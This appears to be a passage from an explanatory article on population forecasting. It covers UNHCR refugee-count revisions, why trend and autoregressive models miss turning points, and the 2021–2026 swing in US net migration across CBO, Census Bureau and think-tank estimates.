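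The August figures come from a UNHCR factsheet that humanitarianweb (2023) reposted. Over the eleven months, the cumulative total rose by almost 200,000 while the active total fell by about 47,000. Because the active share fell, one overlap between the two series is not enough to convert the old one. Multiplying the old series by the June share of 62% would put the active total for September 2022 at about 936,000, some 80,000 too low.

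The remaining check is to compare the stock with recorded flows, such as border crossings, and with counts in the places people could have moved to. The European count fell by 2.3 million refugees between May and July 2023. That many people had not moved to other continents, because UNHCR had recorded only 358,300 refugees beyond Europe in total by late July.

A count from another source is evidence against a mass return to Ukraine. OPORA, a Ukrainian civic network, obtained the foreign ministry's figures for all Ukrainian citizens abroad. The total rose from 7,989,027 on 1 February to 8,177,638 on 21 June, but a mass return should have lowered it. It is close to UNHCR's old total only by coincidence, since it covers the whole world and includes citizens who are not refugees. UNHCR's *Mid year trends 2023* (2023) reports 5.9 million refugees from Ukraine, which agrees with the revised count,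 but this is weaker evidence because the agency tries to keep its two sets of statistics consistent.

UNHCR's border-crossing figures count journeys, so a commuter can appear many times, and the records of people returning to Ukraine leave out the Russian border. Comparing a count with these flow records can rule out the return of 2 million people but not of 50,000.

These checks may leave a case unresolved. *Professional Practice of Ukrainian Doctors in Germany and Poland* cites 6.9 million refugees from Ukraine worldwide in April 2025. UNHCR's *Ukraine Situation Flash Update #81* (2025) gives 5,619,670 for May, almost 1.3 million fewer. Such a large fall in about a month suggests another reporting break. The difference is close to the 1,275,315 refugees that UNHCR had recorded in Russia, so UNHCR may well have changed how it counted them. Confirming this would require a method note or a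 list of countries on the same basis for both months.

### Forecasting the reporting rules

A forecaster of a published figure has to predict both what will happen to the population and how the agency will count it. A perfect forecast of refugee movements made in May 2023 would still have missed UNHCR's July figure by more than 2 million.

Earlier warnings showed which way the count would move, but not when. The gap between active and cumulative registrations in Poland had been visible since at least September 2022. The Russian figure had not changed since October 2022, and UNHCR had marked it as awaiting an update. UNHCR had also changed its main measure once before, in June 2022, from border crossings to individual refugees recorded.

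Suppose a forecaster in May had put the chance of a revision by July at 10%, and expected a count of 8.37 million without a revision and 6.0 million with one. The weighted average is 8.13 million, which neither outcome would produce. Giving both forecasts with their probabilities would be more useful to a reader than giving the average.

Other rule changes come on a known date. The CPS adopts new population controls every year, so a forecaster can expect a jump and estimate its size from newer migration data. Likewise, UNHCR would have less reason to keep its frozen figure after Italy's deadline of March 2026.

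The rules for projecting population controls can change as well. The Census Bureau used to assume that net migration would stay at its latest estimated level, which would have meant 1.3 million people in the year to mid-2026. Because immigration had been falling since January 2025, staff dropped this rule and assumed about 321,000. A forecaster who correctly predicted the Bureau's 2025 estimate but expected it to apply the usual rule would have overshot its projection for July 2026 by about a million people.

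## Why extrapolating models keep projecting the old direction

When a population that has grown for decades begins to shrink, forecasts based on its past counts usually keep projecting growth for years. This is mostly because a few years of decline barely change a slope, drift or mean estimated from a long record.

### Twenty years up and five years down

Suppose a population rises by 10 a year for 20 years, from 0 to 200, and then falls by 10 a year for five years, to 150. The figures are thousands of people above a base of 1 million, so 150 means 1.15 million people. The decline continues, and the next value is 140. Four simple methods, applied in year 25, give these forecasts:

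| Method | Projected change per year | Year 26 (actual 140) | Year 30 (actual 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line through all 26 counts | +7.7 | 218 | 248 |
| Random walk with drift | +6 | 156 | 180 |
| No change | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Repeat the last change | −10 | 140 | 100 |

The line does worst because its slope is still positive and its forecast starts from its own year-25 value of 210 rather than the actual count of 150. The random walk starts from 150, so only its drift is wrong.

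Both slopes are averages of the 25 yearly changes. The drift gives each change the same weight, so 20 rises and five falls of 10 average (200 − 50)/25 = 6. The least-squares slope gives more weight to changes in the middle of the record. With n counts, the weight of the j-th change is

6·j·(n − j) / (n·(n² − 1))

Here n is 26. The 13th change has a weight of 5.8%, and the 25th has only 0.9%. The five falls are a fifth of the changes but have only 11.5% of the weight, so the slope is 7.7. The newest change is the best evidence of a recent break, but it and the oldest change have the smallest weights.

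If the population keeps falling by 10 a year, the two slopes adjust very slowly:

| Years of decline | Slope of the line | Line's next forecast minus actual | Drift | Random walk's next forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 78 | 6.0 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 99 | 3.3 | 13 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 107 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 108 | 0.0 | 10 |
| 21 | −0.4 | 107 | −0.2 | 10 |

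The drift and the line's slope both turn negative only in the 21st year of decline, when the fall has lasted longer than the rise. The drift stays positive until the population drops below the first count in the record, so a faster fall would turn it negative sooner. The line's error grows for 20 years even as its slope flattens, because the population keeps moving further from the line.

Repeating the last change works perfectly here only because the example has no random variation. If every count had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the random error in this forecast would have a standard deviation of about 24, compared with 14 for "no change". Repeating the last change also missed the turn. In year 20 it forecast 210 for year 21, as did the line and the random walk, but the actual count was 190.

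Published projections can miss a change in the growth rate in the same way. *Evaluation and analysis of the projected population of China* compared nine sets of projections with the actual population from 2010 to 2020, and most did not show the slowdown in growth after 2017. In *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, Makridakis (1981) argued that all statistical forecasting assumes stable patterns, and that forecasters tend to forget this assumption or leave it unstated.

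### The bias after a shift in the mean

Suppose a population's yearly growth varies randomly around a mean θ, and the forecaster knows θ and uses it as the forecast. The mean then moves to θ*. Growth in the next year is θ* + e, where e is a random error, so the forecast error (actual minus forecast) is

(θ* + e) − θ

The random part averages zero, which leaves an average error of θ* − θ. If mean growth falls from 100,000 to 40,000, forecasts of growth are on average 60,000 too high every year until the forecaster updates θ. These errors add up, so a five-year forecast of the population is 300,000 too high. Clements and Hendry, with Castle and other colleagues, have based much of their theory of forecast failure on this result.

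If the forecaster averages the whole record, updating the estimate reduces the bias only slowly. With T years at the old mean θ and k years at the new mean θ*, the average is (T·θ + k·θ*)/(T + k), so the fraction of the original bias that remains is T/(T + k). After 50 years at the old mean, 91% of the bias remains five years after the shift, 83% after ten, and half after 50. Averaging only the most recent years corrects the bias faster but gives noisier estimates.

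The Economics Observatory notes that forecasts can also fail systematically when a trend departs gradually from past growth rates. A gradual shift may be harder to notice than a sudden one because the first errors are small.

### Why an autoregression keeps forecasting a recovery

Forecasters often project net migration with an AR(1), in which a fraction φ of any departure from the mean survives into the next year. (Much of the forecasting literature writes this persistence as ρ.) Suppose the mean moves from μ to μ* while φ stays the same. If net migration in the latest year is M(T), then h years later it will be

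μ* + φ^h·(M(T) − μ*) + random errors

whereas a forecaster who still uses the old mean predicts

μ + φ^h·(M(T) − μ)

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome cancels M(T) and leaves an expected error of

(1 − φ^h)·(μ* − μ)

For example, suppose φ is 0.8 and mean net migration falls from 1 million to 0. The table compares, in thousands, a forecast made just before the change takes effect with one made years later, when net migration has settled at 0.

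| Years ahead | Early forecast | Expected outcome | Later forecast | Expected outcome | Expected error in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 640 | 360 | 0 | −360 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 328 | 672 | 0 | −672 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 107 | 893 | 0 | −893 |

The early forecaster expects net migration to stay at 1 million while it slides towards 0. The later forecaster knows that migration is 0 but still uses the old mean, so they treat this as a temporary shortfall of 1 million and expect a fifth of the gap to close within a year. The next year migration is still 0, and the same calculation again forecasts a recovery. If migration stays at 0, each forecast overstates total net migration over the following five years by 2.3 million.

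More recent data do not reduce the bias, because M(T) cancels. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows that this holds for a broad class of models that return to an equilibrium, whose biases are the same whether the forecast starts before or after the break. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the class includes vector autoregressions, which relate several series to each other's past values, and many of the large models that economists use.

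The UN's default method for net migration also assumes a return to the mean. UN analysts made the same assumption for Germany by judgement, which carries the same risk: the forecast will be wrong if the recent surge reflects a shift in the mean rather than a temporary rise.

A higher φ makes the bias smaller. At φ = 1 the bias disappears, because the model is a random walk without drift and has no mean to return to. When a forecaster re-estimates an AR(1) on a record that contains an unrecognised break, the estimate of φ moves towards 1, because long stretches at two different levels look like very persistent departures from a single mean.

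Suppose migration was 1 million a year for 40 years and then 0 for ten, which makes the average 800,000, and the estimate of φ rises from 0.8 to 0.95. If migration stays at 0, the forecast for next year is only 40,000 too high. It would be 160,000 too high if the estimate had stayed at 0.8.

In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted an AR(1) model to the logarithm of monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020, a period that included the record fall during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The model described those two years very poorly, but its one-month-ahead forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were good.

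When Castle and colleagues added variables for three unusual months and four changes of level to their GDP model, it fitted the past much better but forecast far worse. Overfitting or an unlucky starting month may have contributed, but they mainly suspect that the lockdowns had also changed the persistence of GDP, which the added variables did not capture. A close fit to a period containing a break is therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast well.

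### Which errors cancel out

Forecasts go wrong for reasons other than a shift in the mean. Hendry divides the error of an autoregressive forecast into eight sources and identifies which do not average out to zero. The examples here apply this breakdown to net migration.

| Source of error | Example | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | A new law lowers typical net migration | Bias, which grows with the horizon towards the full size of the shift |
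| Change in persistence | Surges fade faster than they used to | Zero if the mean is unchanged |
| Wrong mean in the model | The forecaster assumes a long-run level that is too high | Bias, though usually near zero if the forecaster estimates the mean from stable data |
| Wrong persistence in the model | The model leaves out the influence of migration two years ago | Zero |
| Chance error in estimating the mean | A short record happens to include several good years | Zero over many samples |
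| Chance error in estimating persistence | The estimate is 0.75 and the true value 0.8 | About zero |
| Error in the starting figure | The agency later revises the latest estimate | Zero if revisions average zero |
| Future random errors | A brief boom attracts workers for one year | Zero |

A change in persistence can cause a large error in a single forecast even though such errors average zero. Suppose net migration is 400,000 above its mean when persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The old model predicts that 320,000 of the excess will remain next year, but only 120,000 does, an error of −200,000. The error would have been +200,000 if migration had been equally far below the mean. Ten years ahead the error is only about −43,000, because most of the excess has gone under either value, whereas an error from a shifted mean grows with the horizon.

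Castle and colleagues emphasise that a change in persistence can also move the mean. If net migration equals 200,000 plus 0.8 times its previous value, its mean is 200,000/(1 − 0.8), or 1 million. If the 0.8 falls to 0.6 and the 200,000 stays the same, the mean drops to 500,000. An analyst therefore has to check how a change in persistence affects the mean before treating it as harmless.

The starting figure is another source of error in population forecasts. Agencies partly extrapolate their newest estimates, so just after a break these estimates are likely to be too close to the old level. In the example with a mean that falls from 1 million to 0, suppose migration has reached 0 but the first estimate is 400,000. The forecast for the following year is then 520,000 instead of 200,000, and the error grows from −200,000 to −520,000. When the agency corrects its estimate, the extra 320,000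 disappears, but the error of −200,000 from the old mean remains.

### When a wrong model does little harm

Castle, Clements and Hendry conclude that mis-specification does relatively little harm without breaks. This may seem surprising, since every population model leaves out most of the reasons people move, marry or have children.

Suppose a region's net migration is 200,000 when unemployment in a neighbouring country is 5%, and rises or falls by 20,000 with each percentage point of unemployment. Unemployment there varies around an average of 5%. A forecaster unaware of this link always predicts 200,000. The forecast is 60,000 too low when unemployment is 8% and 60,000 too high when it is 2%, but the errors average zero. Adding unemployment to the model would make the forecasts more precise without changing their average error.

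If unemployment then settles around 9%, forecasts are on average 80,000 too low every year. The link between unemployment and migration hasn't changed, but the forecaster's model has a location shift because it omits unemployment, whose average has moved. Including unemployment in the model would not have prevented the error if the forecaster had still expected it to average 5%.

So the claim holds only if the averages of the omitted influences stay constant, the model has the right kind of constant or trend, and its mean makes past errors average zero. Most estimation methods ensure the last condition, but setting the mean by judgement, as UN analysts did for migration in some countries, does not. The imposed rate may still be better than the estimated one.

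Population totals often fail these conditions. The linear trend fitted to the ageing country described earlier had the wrong form, so the forecast failed even though no break occurred. A model of births can also fail the conditions if it leaves out the number of potential mothers, whose average can change for decades. The claim therefore fits migration rates and other series that vary around a stable mean better than it fits population counts.

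The Economics Observatory describes forecast failure as outcomes that are many standard errors away from the forecasts. A crude model that has always missed by 50,000 and still does hasn't failed by this definition, though a town planning its schools may find it useless.

### Why prediction intervals are too narrow after a break

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. Forecasters usually derive its width from the size of the model's past errors, so an interval estimated before a break reflects only the uncertainty of the old regime.

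Suppose a region's net migration has varied around 20,000 with a standard deviation of 5,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from 10,200 to 29,800. After the mean falls to 12,000, that interval contains the outcome only 64% of the time, and nearly all the other outcomes fall below it. An 80% interval contains 37% of outcomes. An interval still centred on 20,000 would need a margin of about 16,200 on each side, instead of 9,800, to reach 95% coverage.

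For the population stock, the problem gets worse each year. If the yearly errors are independent, the standard deviation of their sum after h years is 5,000·√h, but the bias is 8,000·h. After four years, the bias is 32,000 and the standard deviation is 10,000, so the 95% interval contains the true population about 11% of the time, and after ten years it almost never does.

Adding some post-break data does not necessarily solve this. In the rise-and-fall example, the usual formula for a least-squares line gives a 95% interval of 170 to 265 for year 26, even though the data include five years of decline. The actual value is 140, well below the interval. The formula assumes independent errors around the line, but the latest counts lie further and further below it. The random walk with drift does better, with an interval of 139 to 173.

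A change in variance alone can also make forecasts unstable (*Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, 2018). If the standard deviation of net migration doubles to 10,000 while the mean stays at 20,000, the old 95% interval contains only 67% of outcomes.

The correlation between errors in different years matters as much as their size. If net migration has an error with a standard deviation of 10,000 in each of 30 years, and these errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 55,000. If the error is the same every year, which is similar to the effect of a lasting shift in the mean, the standard deviation of the sum is 300,000.

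*Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?*, a study of Norway, simulates births, deaths and migration with errors that are only partly correlated over time. Its mean forecast for 2060 is 6.11 million people, with an 80% interval of 5.50 to 6.77 million. Statistics Norway's low and high variants span a wider range, 5.18 to 7.09 million, because each assumes that fertility, life expectancy and migration all stay low, or all stay high, in every year.

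The study's approach is more realistic for ordinary fluctuations. But if annual net migration fell by 20,000 in 2030 and stayed at the lower level, that alone would reduce the 2060 population by 600,000, which is almost the full gap between the mean forecast and the bottom of the 80% interval. The low variant comes closer to describing such a break, though it has no probability attached.

Forecasters can make their intervals too narrow by removing unusual years from the record. Hendry warns that once an analyst explains a past shock with a special variable, the remaining errors understate the uncertainty about future shocks. Suppose migration deviates from its mean by 40,000 in one year out of 50, and the standard deviation in the other 49 is 5,000. Including the unusual year raises the standard deviation to about 7,500. Leaving that year out may be sensible when estimating the mean, but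 a forecaster who also leaves it out when calculating the interval assumes that nothing similar will happen again.

Swanson and Tayman used an ARIMA model to estimate the uncertainty of a cohort-component forecast of world population. Their results resembled the UN's probabilistic forecast but showed more uncertainty. The wider interval gives some extra protection, but an ARIMA model still estimates uncertainty from past variation, so it can't give the probability of a kind of break that isn't in the record.

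A break can also make forecast intervals too wide. If the break is already in the data and the analyst hasn't modelled it, the large errors around it can inflate the estimated uncertainty for years. For example, the simple AR(1) for UK GDP had far smaller forecast errors after 2020 than during the lockdowns, so an interval based on the lockdown errors would have been too wide.

### Assumption drag

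Experts who forecast by judgement can also hold on to the old direction. Ascher (1978), in *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners*, examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. Forecasters use his term "assumption drag" to describe continuing to use an assumption after the data have begun to contradict it.

Population forecasts typically start projecting an outdated trend when a birth rate or migration figure departs from it and experts mistake a lasting change for a random fluctuation. They keep the old assumption and repeatedly make large errors in the same direction, which shrink once they accept the new trend. Long-held assumptions can also cause errors before any contrary data arrive. The Council on Contemporary Families' *Don't Panic* recounts that US experts in the 1930s missed the baby boom because they assumed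 that low fertility would continue.

Unlike a least-squares line, an expert can abandon the old trend as soon as a government closes a border. But experts can also adjust more slowly than a formula, because nothing forces them to revise their assumptions when new data arrive.

Some delay is reasonable. In the earlier example of a region where mean net migration may have dropped from 20,000 to 12,000, the probability of a drop rises from 16% to 48% and then 78% over three low years. A forecaster who weights the two means by these probabilities would use about 18,700, then 16,200, then 13,800. But if the previous 50 years averaged 20,000, the average of the whole record, including the three low years, would still be above 19,500.

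On those figures, a forecaster who still assumes 20,000 after the third low year shows assumption drag. But a forecaster who switched to 12,000 after the first low year would have had an 84% chance of mistaking a random fluctuation for a break.

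## Migration reversals and the United States from 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, net migration to the United States rose above 3 million a year and then fell below zero. Published forecasts missed the size of both the rise and the fall. In December 2026, three economists estimated that net migration had fallen far enough to make the population shrink.

### The surge and its end

The US population grew by 0.1% in the year to July 2021, the slowest rate since the country's founding, according to the Census Bureau's *COVID-19, Declining Birth Rates and International Migration Resulted in Historically Small Population* (2021). Net migration then reached 2.9 million in 2022 and 3.6 million in 2023, before falling to 2.2 million in 2024. These migration figures come from a study by Veuger, Edelberg and Watson, of the think tanks the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution,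 reported in The Straits Times' *US population poised for historic decline under Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026).

For comparison, net migration averaged 1.1 million a year from 1990 to 2021, according to *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for Congress. CBO attributes most of the surge to "other foreign nationals", mainly people who entered illegally, overstayed a visa, or received temporary permission to enter while awaiting an immigration hearing. Net immigration in this category rose from an average of −130,000 a year in the 2010s to 2.4 million in 2023.

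It dropped to 1.3 million in 2024, after an executive order in June suspended most entries at the southern border. In January 2025 a new administration closed that border to asylum seekers and cancelled several entry programmes. CBO puts the 2025 figure at −360,000. The decline therefore began about seven months before the change of government.

Edelberg, Veuger and Watson (2026), in *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026*, break arrivals down by route:

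| Route | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Released at the border with temporary permission or a court date | 1,410,000 | 67,000 to 70,000 |
| Entered without meeting an official | 270,000 | 22,000 to 39,000 |
| Temporary visas, excluding short visits | 2,170,000 | 1,940,000 to 1,990,000 |
| Green cards issued abroad | 670,000 | 560,000 to 575,000 |
| Refugees | 105,000 | 7,600 to 12,000 |

The total falls from 4.6 million to between 2.6 and 2.7 million, and releases at the border account for two thirds of the drop.

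Departures changed far less than arrivals. *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (Gooding, 2026) reports the economists' later estimates of 2.5 million departures in 2024, 2.6 to 2.8 million in 2025 and 2.5 to 2.7 million in 2026. So net migration turned negative mainly because fewer people came. Deportations by ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, rose only from about 285,000 in 2024 to just over 310,000 in 2025.

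### What forecasters published, in date order

| Published | Forecaster | Net migration in 2025 | Net migration in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CBO | 2.0 million | 1.6 million |
| June 2025 | Social Security trustees | about 2.1 million | |
| January 2026 | CBO | 410,000 | 570,000 |
| January 2026 | Edelberg, Veuger and Watson | −295,000 to −10,000 | −925,000 to +185,000 |
| January 2026 | Census Bureau (years to June) | 1.3 million | 321,000 |
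| December 2026 | Veuger, Edelberg and Watson | −260,000 to −70,000 | −890,000 to −340,000 |

CBO published its first forecast on 13 January 2025, a week before the new administration took office. The agency assumes that existing laws and policies continue, so its projections leave out policy changes. By CBO's current estimate, the 2025 figure was 1.6 million too high, and the agency attributes the error largely to actions the administration took after 20 January. The Social Security trustees published their projections in June but based them on conditions in December 2024.

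Each Congressional Budget Office revision also lowered the projected long-run population. *The Demographic Outlook* (2025) projected 372 million people in 2055. *An Update to the Demographic Outlook, 2025 to 2055*, published in September 2025, lowered this to 367 million, and the January 2026 edition lowered it to 364 million.

In January 2026, CBO still projected that the population would grow until 2056. It expected net immigration to rise from 410,000 in 2025 to nearly a million a year in 2028–2030 and about 1.2 million a year from 2037. An AR(1) model would forecast the same return to an old mean. The Census Bureau's long-range projections, last published in 2023, have the population decline starting in 2081.

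### The rule the Census Bureau dropped

The U.S. Census Bureau used to hold net migration at its last estimated level in its monthly projections, which amounts to treating migration as a random walk without drift. That is a reasonable default when nobody can tell which way migration will move next.

In January 2026 the rule would have meant 1.3 million net migrants in each of the three years to mid-2028. But that figure covered July 2024 to June 2025, a year that spanned two very different immigration policies. If, for illustration, a million of these migrants came in the first six months and 300,000 in the next six, the latest pace would be 600,000 a year, less than half the figure carried forward. Doubling the latest half-year's figure can also mislead, because most foreign students arrive in the autumn.

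Bureau staff instead used monthly records to estimate how far immigration had fallen since January 2025. They also assumed that emigration among migrants from Mexico and other Latin American countries would double. This gave net migration of 321,000 for the year to mid-2026. As before, they held the starting figure constant for the next two years. The old starting figure would have added 2.9 million more people over the three years.

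The Bureau may already have departed from the rule a year earlier. According to Edelberg and colleagues' work on measuring the surge, the December 2024 projections assumed net immigration only modestly above its pre-surge level. The Bureau then estimated net immigration for the latest year at 2.8 million, so staff can't have carried all of it forward.

### The estimate of a shrinking population

The American Enterprise Institute's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), the December study itself, projects that the US population declines in 2026 at the midpoint of its migration range. Brown (2026), in *America's population may already be shrinking*, gives the other half of the calculation, about 500,000 more births than deaths:

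| Position in the range | Net migration, 2026 | Natural increase | Population change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −890,000 | 500,000 | −390,000 |
| Midpoint | −615,000 | 500,000 | −115,000 |
| Top | −340,000 | 500,000 | +160,000 |

This is an estimate made from incomplete data before the year had ended. The population shrinks only if net migration is below −500,000, and 71% of the range lies below that point. The probability of a decline would be 71% if every value in the range were equally likely, but the published summary does not give probabilities for the range.

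Whether the population is projected to grow or shrink depends on small differences in net migration. In January 2026, the net migration midpoint for the same year was −370,000, which would have left the population growing by 130,000. The economists later lowered the midpoint by 245,000, or about 0.07% of the population of 343 million, which turned the projected growth into a decline.

### Calendar years and years to June

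The Census Bureau's years run from July to June, whereas CBO and the think-tank economists use calendar years. Averaging two neighbouring calendar years gives a rough conversion, which assumes that migration was spread evenly within each year. The table uses the midpoints of the economists' December ranges.

| Year to 30 June | Census Bureau | CBO, converted | Veuger, Edelberg and Watson, converted |
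|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.7 million | 2.9 million | 2.9 million |
| 2025 | 1.3 million | 1.4 million | 1.0 million |
| 2026 | 321,000 (projection) | 490,000 | −390,000 |

Most of the gap between the Bureau's net migration figure for "2025" (1.3 million) and CBO's (410,000) comes from the dates they cover. The Bureau's year includes the second half of 2024, when many more people were arriving. The economists' negative figure for the year to mid-2026, however, reflects a real disagreement with both agencies.

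The Bureau is due to publish its estimate for 1 July 2026 on 17 December, and it could report a growing population even if the population does shrink over calendar 2026. On the converted midpoint, net migration of −390,000 and natural increase of 500,000 would leave growth of 110,000 in the year to mid-2026. That margin is small, and it would be smaller if migration kept falling during 2025, because the even split would then overstate migration in the second half of that year.

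### Why the estimates differ

CBO and the think-tank economists Edelberg, Veuger and Watson use similar methods, adding up arrivals and departures by category. They disagree mainly about voluntary departures. CBO assumes these fall when enforcement tightens, while the economists assume they rise. Either is possible, because some immigrants leave to avoid detention while others stay for fear they could never return. Researchers believe many stayed for that reason when border enforcement increased in the 1990s.

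For 2025, the economists' January report added 210,000 to 405,000 voluntary departures to the normal outflow, though the economists acknowledged that they had little data. It also included more deportations than CBO did. Its midpoint estimate was about 550,000 below CBO's figure.

Some evidence supports a rise in departures, including the Mexican household survey that led the Census Bureau to raise its emigration estimates. Immigration courts also recorded about 40,000 voluntary departures in 2025, up from 10,000. This evidence makes the economists' assumption that departures rose more plausible than CBO's assumption. But 40,000 is a small part of the increase the economists assume, so the size of that increase is still largely a matter of judgement.

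Part of the gap for 2026 comes from timing. CBO's figure reflected policies in place on 30 September 2025. In January 2026 the economists' midpoint was 940,000 below it. By December the economists had revised their figure but CBO had not, and the gap had grown to nearly 1.2 million.

The Census Bureau relies more on the American Community Survey. This survey lags behind events and, according to Edelberg and colleagues, misses many immigrants. The resulting estimates also do not separate immigrants by legal category.

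The Department of Homeland Security gave a far larger figure in December 2025, claiming that 2.5 million illegal immigrants had left that year. Edelberg, Veuger and Watson found that the department had added 622,000 removals to a fall of 1.9 million in the foreign-born population. The 1.9 million probably came from the labour force survey, whose fixed population controls make it unsuitable for this purpose. The sum also counts removed people twice, because the fall in the number of residents already includes them.

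### First ever, or first since 1918?

News reports disagreed about how unusual a fall would be. The Straits Times called it the first since officials began measuring the population in 1790. Hall (2026), in *U.S. Population Set for Historic Decline Due to Trump's Immigration Crackdown*, called it the first since 1918. The Census Bureau's *No. HS-1. Population*, a table of annual estimates from 1900 to 2002, shows that the answer depends on whether soldiers abroad count:

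| Year to 1 July | Change in resident population | Change including armed forces abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | −60,000 | +1,136,000 |
| 1944 | −1,360,000 | +1,658,000 |
| 1945 | −404,000 | +1,531,000 |

A fall in the resident population in 2026 would be the first since 1945. The table shows no annual fall when the armed forces abroad are included, but it gives that total only for 1917–1919 and from 1930 onwards. The table's annual figures begin in 1900, so the claim about every year since 1790 needs other evidence for the 19th century.

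The 1918 date probably comes from a series that mixes the two definitions. The Census Bureau's long series on FRED, a data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, includes forces overseas only from 1940 to 1979. It therefore shows the fall of 1918 but not the larger falls of 1944 and 1945.

The wartime falls reversed when the troops came home. The resident population fell by an average of 882,000 a year in the two years to July 1945. A forecaster who extended that decline would have expected 131.6 million residents in July 1946, but the actual number was 140.1 million. The forecaster could have seen from military records that millions of Americans were abroad and likely to return. In 2026, no comparable group is waiting to come back after the 2025 fall in immigration, so any recovery would depend on new arrivals.

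### Errors about the past and about the future

The US forecasts were wrong about the recent past as well as the future. In September 2025, CBO estimated net immigration in 2024 at about 2.8 million. By January 2026 it had cut the estimate to 2.3 million, mainly because of new information on people who had crossed the border without meeting an official.

A forecaster who carried the September figure for 2024, 2.8 million, forward to 2025 would have exceeded CBO's current estimate of 410,000 by 2.4 million. Of that error, 500,000 comes from the wrong starting figure and 1.9 million from the fall in migration during 2025, so better measurement of 2024 would have removed only about a fifth of it.

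The size of a forecast error also depends on which estimate is used as the outcome. CBO's January 2025 forecast of 2.0 million was 1.6 million too high compared with CBO's own later figure. It was about 2.2 million too high compared with −165,000, the midpoint of the economists' December range for 2025.

Estimates of the surge still differ more than estimates of the decline. CBO counts 8.6 million net immigrants from the start of 2020 to the end of 2023, while the Census Bureau's 2024 estimates give 4.4 million from April 2020 to July 2023. Removing half of CBO's 2023 figure makes the periods more comparable but leaves a gap of about 2.4 million. Edelberg and colleagues likewise report a cumulative difference of more than 2 million.

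The size of the population is equally uncertain. Between September 2025 and January 2026, CBO lowered its estimate of the 2025 population by 1.8 million, mainly because new data showed a smaller population in 2021. That revision is more than 15 times the projected fall of 115,000 in 2026. The comparison overstates how hard it is to tell whether the population is shrinking, because an error that is the same at the start and end of a year doesn't affect the estimated change, although errors in that year's arrivals and departures do.

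### How simple rules would have performed

The table shows a small test of four standard forecasting rules, each applied one year ahead to the December study's US estimates. For 2025 and 2026, the test uses the midpoints of the study's ranges. Errors are actual minus forecast, in millions of people.

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the last year forward | −1.4 | −2.4 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
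| Always forecast the 1990–2021 average of 1.1 million | +1.1 | −1.3 | −1.7 | 1.4 |
| AR(1) with a mean of 1.1 million and φ = 0.8 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Repeat the last change | −2.1 | −1.0 | +1.9 | 1.7 |

Three years are too few to rank the rules, and the test makes all of them look more accurate than they would have been, because it uses revised figures that nobody had at the time. Even so, each rule's average error exceeds 1.1 million, a year's net migration before the surge. Repeating the last change did best in 2025, when migration was still falling fast, and worst in 2026, when the fall slowed.

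The AR(1) model, a one-line formula, forecasts 1.98 million for 2025. The agencies' detailed projections by category were about the same, at 2.0 million from CBO and 2.1 million from the trustees. Both methods assumed that the surge would fade gradually towards normal levels.

Published ranges did poorly too. The Census Bureau's 2023 projections included scenarios with net immigration about 50% above and below the main series. CBO's estimates of actual net immigration exceeded the high scenario by 1.9 million in 2023 and by 674,000 in 2024. The think-tank economists' negative figures for 2025 and 2026 fall below the low scenario, which is positive. If those figures are right, migration was outside the range four years in a row. CBO's own figures for 2025 and 2026 are not below the range. The Bureau gave the range no probability, so this isn't a formal failure of coverage, but the range would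 have badly misled a planner who treated it as the likely limits.

The economists' range for 2026 has held up better. In January it ran from −925,000 to +185,000, and the December range lies inside it at half the width. This is a weak test because the same economists produced both ranges with much the same method. The January range may also have held up partly because two errors offset each other. In January the economists assumed between 310,000 and 510,000 deportations in 2026, but in December they projected 284,000 to 308,000. Fewer deportations should have raised net migration, but tighter restrictions on legal immigration reduced arrivals by more than they had expected.

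### Whether the fall will last

Two years of low migration are too few to tell whether the mean has shifted permanently, and forecasters have made different assumptions. CBO treats most of the fall as temporary, and the Census Bureau holds its low figure constant to mid-2028. In the economists' low scenario, restrictions persist and the population shrinks by about 700,000 a year in 2027 and 2028.

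Evidence from outside the series is mixed on whether immigration will recover. The December study forecasts that green card numbers will stay far below their 2024 level through 2028, according to Gooding. But after the November 2026 elections, the president conceded that the deportation policy may have been "too tough" and suggested a deal with Congress, although the White House still says that large-scale enforcement will continue. Since the fall came mainly from policy, a change of policy could reverse much of it. The speed of any recovery is less certain, because the restrictions may have discouraged people from planning to move.

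The level of migration needed to avoid a population decline is rising. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) now expects deaths to exceed births from 2030, whereas in *The Demographic Outlook* (2024) it expected this only by 2040. If natural increase falls evenly from 500,000 in 2026 to zero in 2030, the population can lose 500,000 people through migration in 2026 without shrinking, but only 250,000 in 2028. If net migration stayed at −340,000, the top of the December range, the population would grow in 2026 and 2027 and shrink from 2028.

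## Turns in fertility and mortality that forecasts missed

Forecasters have missed large turns in fertility and mortality, even though births and deaths usually change more gradually than migration and the size of the age groups that account for most of them is already known. In some cases the rate fell or rose for decades after forecasters had assumed it would stay constant. In others it jumped and then gradually returned toward its earlier level.

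### The baby boom and the fall that followed

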